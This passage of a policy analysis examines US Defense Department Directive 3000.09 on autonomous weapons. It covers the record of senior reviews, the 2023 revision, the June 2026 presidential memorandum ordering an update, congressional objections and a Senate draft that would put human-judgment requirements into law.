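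Dan Saxon of Leiden University College argues in *A human touch* (2016) that as autonomous technology gets faster, the pressure for military advantage will eventually make the standard "ineffective and irrelevant". He also thinks the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is fading. His example is the US military's long-range anti-ship missile, which the United States classes as semi-autonomous even though it can fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight.

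Horowitz's reading offers a reply to the argument from speed. If the necessary judgment comes before launch, nobody has to think as fast as the missile. This saves the standard but changes what the human is judging. Unlike a pilot watching a particular ship, a commander who releases a missile hundreds of miles away decides about whatever the missile is likely to find, using information that gets older throughout the flight. The American paper illustrates this danger with a ceasefire agreed between authorization and attack. The directive's safeguard is its time limit on engagements, which is more concrete than the word "appropriate" and may restrain the use of long-range weapons more.

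### The record of senior reviews

The best test of the standard would be a list of weapons that officials rejected or changed because of it, but no such list is public. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had triggered the complete process, as FedScoop reported in *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). The senior review therefore cannot have stopped a weapon for at least most of its first decade.

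Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. That August, a senior department expert told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" but could not say much more because the details were classified. In September, a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. When the reporter asked again whether any autonomous weapon had been reviewed, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason.

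One reading of this record is that the standard led the services to keep people in charge. Horowitz said in 2022 that the policy had established a strong commitment to human judgment. Anduril's Altius drones fit this account. They can recognize and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, as Just Security recounts. Showing that the directive was responsible would require evidence that a service or company wanted more autonomy and gave it up because of the standard. Without that evidence, people may have stayed in charge because the technology was too unreliable or because nobody wanted it yet. Waxman and Anderson expected full autonomy to remain rare for the foreseeable future.

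Horowitz wrote in 2025 that many people inside the Pentagon had believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and that such myths were holding back development. If he is right, the directive did restrain people, but part of that restraint came from a misreading that the department was trying to correct.

A less flattering possibility is that program offices avoid the review by building or labeling weapons so that they fall just outside it. Saxon's anti-ship missile raises this suspicion, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves room for avoidance because it lets an operator select a whole group of targets. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. But the directive also invites program offices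 to choose exempt designs, and a drone that really does wait for an operator's decision is a success for the policy. To prove avoidance, one would have to show that weapons classed as semi-autonomous select their own targets in practice, or that operators almost never refuse what the machine proposes. Records from exercises could show how long operators take to decide and how often they refuse.

The third reading is that reviews have taken place since 2023 and the department has classified them. The August 2023 remark supports this directly, and officials' willingness to give the number while it was zero also suggests it. A count of the reviews begun, approved and refused would be enough to confirm this reading, and it need not identify any weapon. But a count of approvals alone would not show that the standard had restrained anybody, because one would also have to know what the reviewers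 made the designers change.

These readings may each be partly true for different years. The public record is consistent with a decade of little demand for weapons that needed review, followed by a period in which some reviews began out of public view. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also of no official statement that it had not. Outsiders also cannot assume that the department follows its own policies when nobody is checking. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's separate AI guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

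Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If the military has this command and still sends hardly any weapons to senior review, avoidance will be a more likely explanation than lack of demand.

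## What did the 2023 revision change, and how secure is a rule the executive can rewrite?

The Defense Department reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023 in a version signed by Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the update to a decade of change in the department and the world, and to internal rules that require periodic reissue. Horowitz, whose office led the rewrite, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, and Inside Defense quoted him as calling the edits "minor clarifications and refinements". Those descriptions are fair for the central standard and the review procedure, but they understate the changes to the exemptions, which let some autonomous weapons skip a review they would have needed under the 2012 text.

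### The two texts side by side

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Central standard | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The same sentence, with "will" for "shall" |
| Definition of an autonomous weapon system | No further intervention by a "human operator" | No further intervention by an "operator", defined as a person |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
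| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending manned installations or, from on board, manned platforms | Also those defending such sites and platforms from elsewhere over a network, and those defending deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not start selecting targets | No separate rule, but a weapon with any intended autonomous mode loses the semi-autonomous exemption |
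| AI | No separate rules | Must follow the department's AI ethics principles and its responsible AI strategy |
| Waiver of senior review | Three officials request it, and it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials may request it, and the clause does not mention the legal review |

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a clause-by-clause commentary, Scharre (2023) wrote that changing the sentence on human judgment would have been very significant because American diplomats relied on it so heavily. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" before "operator" has no effect, though it looks alarming. A Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that "will" had replaced "shall" only to follow the department's style guide.

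The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is more substantial. Scharre called it a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch counted the new phrase six times. But the new wording is more accurate, because no test program can ensure that a weapon will behave as expected against an inventive enemy, as Human Rights Watch and its Harvard partner had themselves argued in 2013. The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expected to help, but it contains no thresholds.

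Scharre concluded from the new geographic limit that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space. The limit is a real addition, and Human Rights Watch welcomed it. But the area it allows depends on the commander's intentions, so a commander who intends a weapon to search an entire strait still satisfies the limit.

### Wider exemptions, tighter paperwork

An anti-missile gun on an uncrewed ship no longer needs senior review, as long as an operator supervises it, even from far away, and it engages only "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment. Scharre pointed out that the old text had kept people close enough to such weapons to shut down a malfunctioning one by hand.

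He also noticed that a weapon defending a crewed vehicle is exempt from senior review only if it is intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks", while the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. The department could therefore skip senior review for a weapon that guards an uncrewed boat against a slowly approaching vessel, even though an operator would have plenty of time to decide. The approaching vessel may have a crew, since a weapon can target equipment with people inside it. Legal review, testing and the standard of human judgment would still apply.

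Other edits made the directive stricter. Many air defense systems, including Aegis and Patriot, can switch between levels of autonomy, and the new text makes clear that a weapon with an autonomous mode does not count as semi-autonomous. The services also need new approval for a weapon if substantial changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it beyond what the reviewers approved. Scharre considered this addition particularly consequential. It suits weapons whose behavior can change through a software update alone.

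The glossary also excludes a general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, from the "specific target groups" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator can therefore choose one formation of tanks but cannot choose "tanks" and let the weapon find them. According to Just Security, the department still needs to explain how narrowly a group must be defined.

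According to Scharre, the old acquisition process had no "box to check" that forced anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review. Under the revision, the department must require program offices to document any conclusion that a weapon is exempt. They should do so before formal development and again before fielding. This is probably the best protection in the new text against offices quietly labeling a weapon semi-autonomous, although the records are internal.

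A one-page flowchart takes officials through the exemptions in a series of yes-or-no questions. If none applies and the reviewers refuse approval, it ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." The new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group includes representatives of the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and of the Joint Staff. It advises the services, when they ask, on whether a weapon needs review and what problems the review might raise, but it has no vote. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz explained that the group gathers information for the senior officials, who still make the decision.

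The revision loosened the waiver clause by removing its exception for legal review. The Deputy Secretary can now waive all the requirements of the senior review, including a completed legal review. A separate clause, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The legal duty therefore survives, but readers now have to compare the two clauses to see that it does.

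The directive repeats the AI principles the department adopted in February 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. This requirement fits poorly with missiles that nobody can call back after launch, which Horowitz considers compatible with the directive.

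Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revised directive, which grew from 15 pages to 24, was more helpful than restrictive. Human Rights Watch worried that clearer procedures might speed up the development of autonomous weapons. Both may be right, since a program office that knows what reviewers want can meet their conditions sooner.

### What Human Rights Watch found missing

Human Rights Watch called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the risks. Its strongest criticism is that, ten years after the first version, the policy still applied only to the Defense Department. It did not cover the CIA or agencies that might use such weapons for law enforcement or border control. A president could therefore avoid the directive's requirements without changing it, by assigning an operation to an agency it does not cover.

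The directive also allows weapons to be sold or transferred abroad under existing procedures for technology security and disclosure. Human Rights Watch argued that the United States loses exclusive control over a weapon once it leaves the country. The department can attach conditions to a sale, but the directive's training and testing requirements do not bind the foreign army that buys the weapon.

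Human Rights Watch also objected to two changes in vocabulary. One was to the definition of an unintended engagement. The old glossary defined it as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects the operators did not mean to target, while the new one refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared the new wording would leave out indirect harm, such as harm to civilians when an attack damages infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the term. The fear seems overstated, because the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

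The department also removed several references to "control", including one in a duty to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. That is a poor reason to delete it from a passage about hijacking, where its meaning was plain, though the new text does require safeguards against interference by unauthorized parties.

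### The order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum does not prescribe new wording, but the update must account for rapidly evolving AI, ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the administration's wider AI policy.

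The administration argues that its predecessors slowed the military's use of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and made the military dependent on single vendors, while competitors developed autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing and reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI, and keeps commanders accountable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that annual reviews will let policy keep pace with the technology, and that precise AI-assisted operations can minimize harm to civilians.

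The argument for frequent review is strong. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that an AI policy could be outdated six months after its adoption. The 2012 directive went more than ten years without a major revision. An update could even extend the safeguards. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone that strikes them. Just Security likewise asked the department to clarify where AI agents that plan operations would fit.

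However, the memorandum never mentions "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is a different test, because an operator who shuts down a swarm after it attacks the wrong convoy has taken corrective action without judging whether to attack the convoy. The memorandum does not order the department either to keep the human judgment standard or to replace it with controllability.

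It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. Just Security described it as still pending on 24 July 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Vincent does not mention the update in a 2 December report on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Senator Gallego's objections

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) warned that an update that weakened safeguards or disrupted reviews could lead to the deaths of American troops, allied forces and civilians in host countries. The United States fights from bases in other countries, he added, and a host government might close its bases or airspace after an accident. He argued that this gives an adversary a reason to cause one, for instance by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon so that it attacks the host's civilians.

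Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this threat, whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and whether the group developing such weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego the following week.

There was no public draft, so Gallego was objecting to changes the department might make. His argument about bases should matter even to officials who care only about military advantage, because he described a rushed weapon as a threat to American power. He also had good reason to question the 90-day deadline, which may be long enough to update a definition but leaves little time to study how new test procedures would work across all the services.

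A Defense Department official assured NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and cited the directive in support. That may be true of current practice, but the directive does not require it. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he also wanted Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force.

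### The January memo

Hegseth had already told the department on 9 January 2026 to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association called unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

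Human Rights Watch interprets a January memo as dropping the requirement of human judgment, but the "any lawful use" instruction does not establish that. The instruction governs what vendors may forbid. The directive still governs the department's own conduct, so the services must put a new autonomous weapon through senior review even if a company permits every lawful use of its model. The president also ordered an update to the directive in June, which implies that it was still in force. The instruction does make the directive more important, because once vendors can no longer set limits, the only ones left are the law and the department's policies, and the department can rewrite its policies.

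### How similar policies have fared

Waxman and Anderson had cited American policies on landmines and cluster munitions as precedents for their approach, but both have proved easy to reverse. When they wrote in 2012, the landmine policy in force dated from February 2004, when George W. Bush's administration abandoned Bill Clinton's plan to work toward joining the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. On 23 September 2014, Barack Obama's administration ruled out using such mines anywhere except the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration cancelled that restriction on 31 January 2020, and Joe Biden's administration restored it on 21 June 2022.

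The Defense Department abandoned its planned ban on older cluster munitions before the ban took effect. In June 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the armed forces to stop using, after 2018, any cluster munition that left more than 1% of its bomblets unexploded. The department could not replace its stocks in time, and on 30 November 2017, about a year before the deadline, it let commanders keep using the old ones.

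Directive 3000.09 has lasted much better. It survived the first Trump administration with only administrative changes, and even NSPM-11 orders an update, not a repeal. But for most of that time the directive required little in practice, since no weapon is known to have completed the senior review in its first decade. It now faces a harder test. Vincent reports that the department wants the Autonomous Warfare Command, whose mission is to build unmanned forces rapidly and at scale, to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. If autonomous weapons become central to American plans, senior officials will find the review a burden for the first time, much as they found the cluster munitions rule a burden in 2017.

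### Would a statute hold?

Congress already has a modest check on changes to the directive. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of making a change, but the requirement gives them no power to block it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which it completed on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and would put the existing review process into law. It would also require that weapons:

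- allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The draft would create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

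NOTUS objected that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like. The department would indeed continue to interpret that phrase, but the requirements around it are more specific, and in places stricter than the directive. A missile that searches for its own target and cannot be recalled might satisfy Horowitz's reading of the standard, but it would be hard to reconcile with the bill's rule that every weapon include a means of intervention. The bill would also require records of target selection, which investigators could use as evidence and which the directive does not explicitly require.

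A statute can also fail in practice. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Still, if the draft became law, a later administration would need a vote in Congress to drop the human-judgment requirement, which the Pentagon can now do by signing a revised directive.

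The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and the Arms Control Association still described it as a committee draft in its July/August issue. It is unclear whether Congress has since enacted these provisions.
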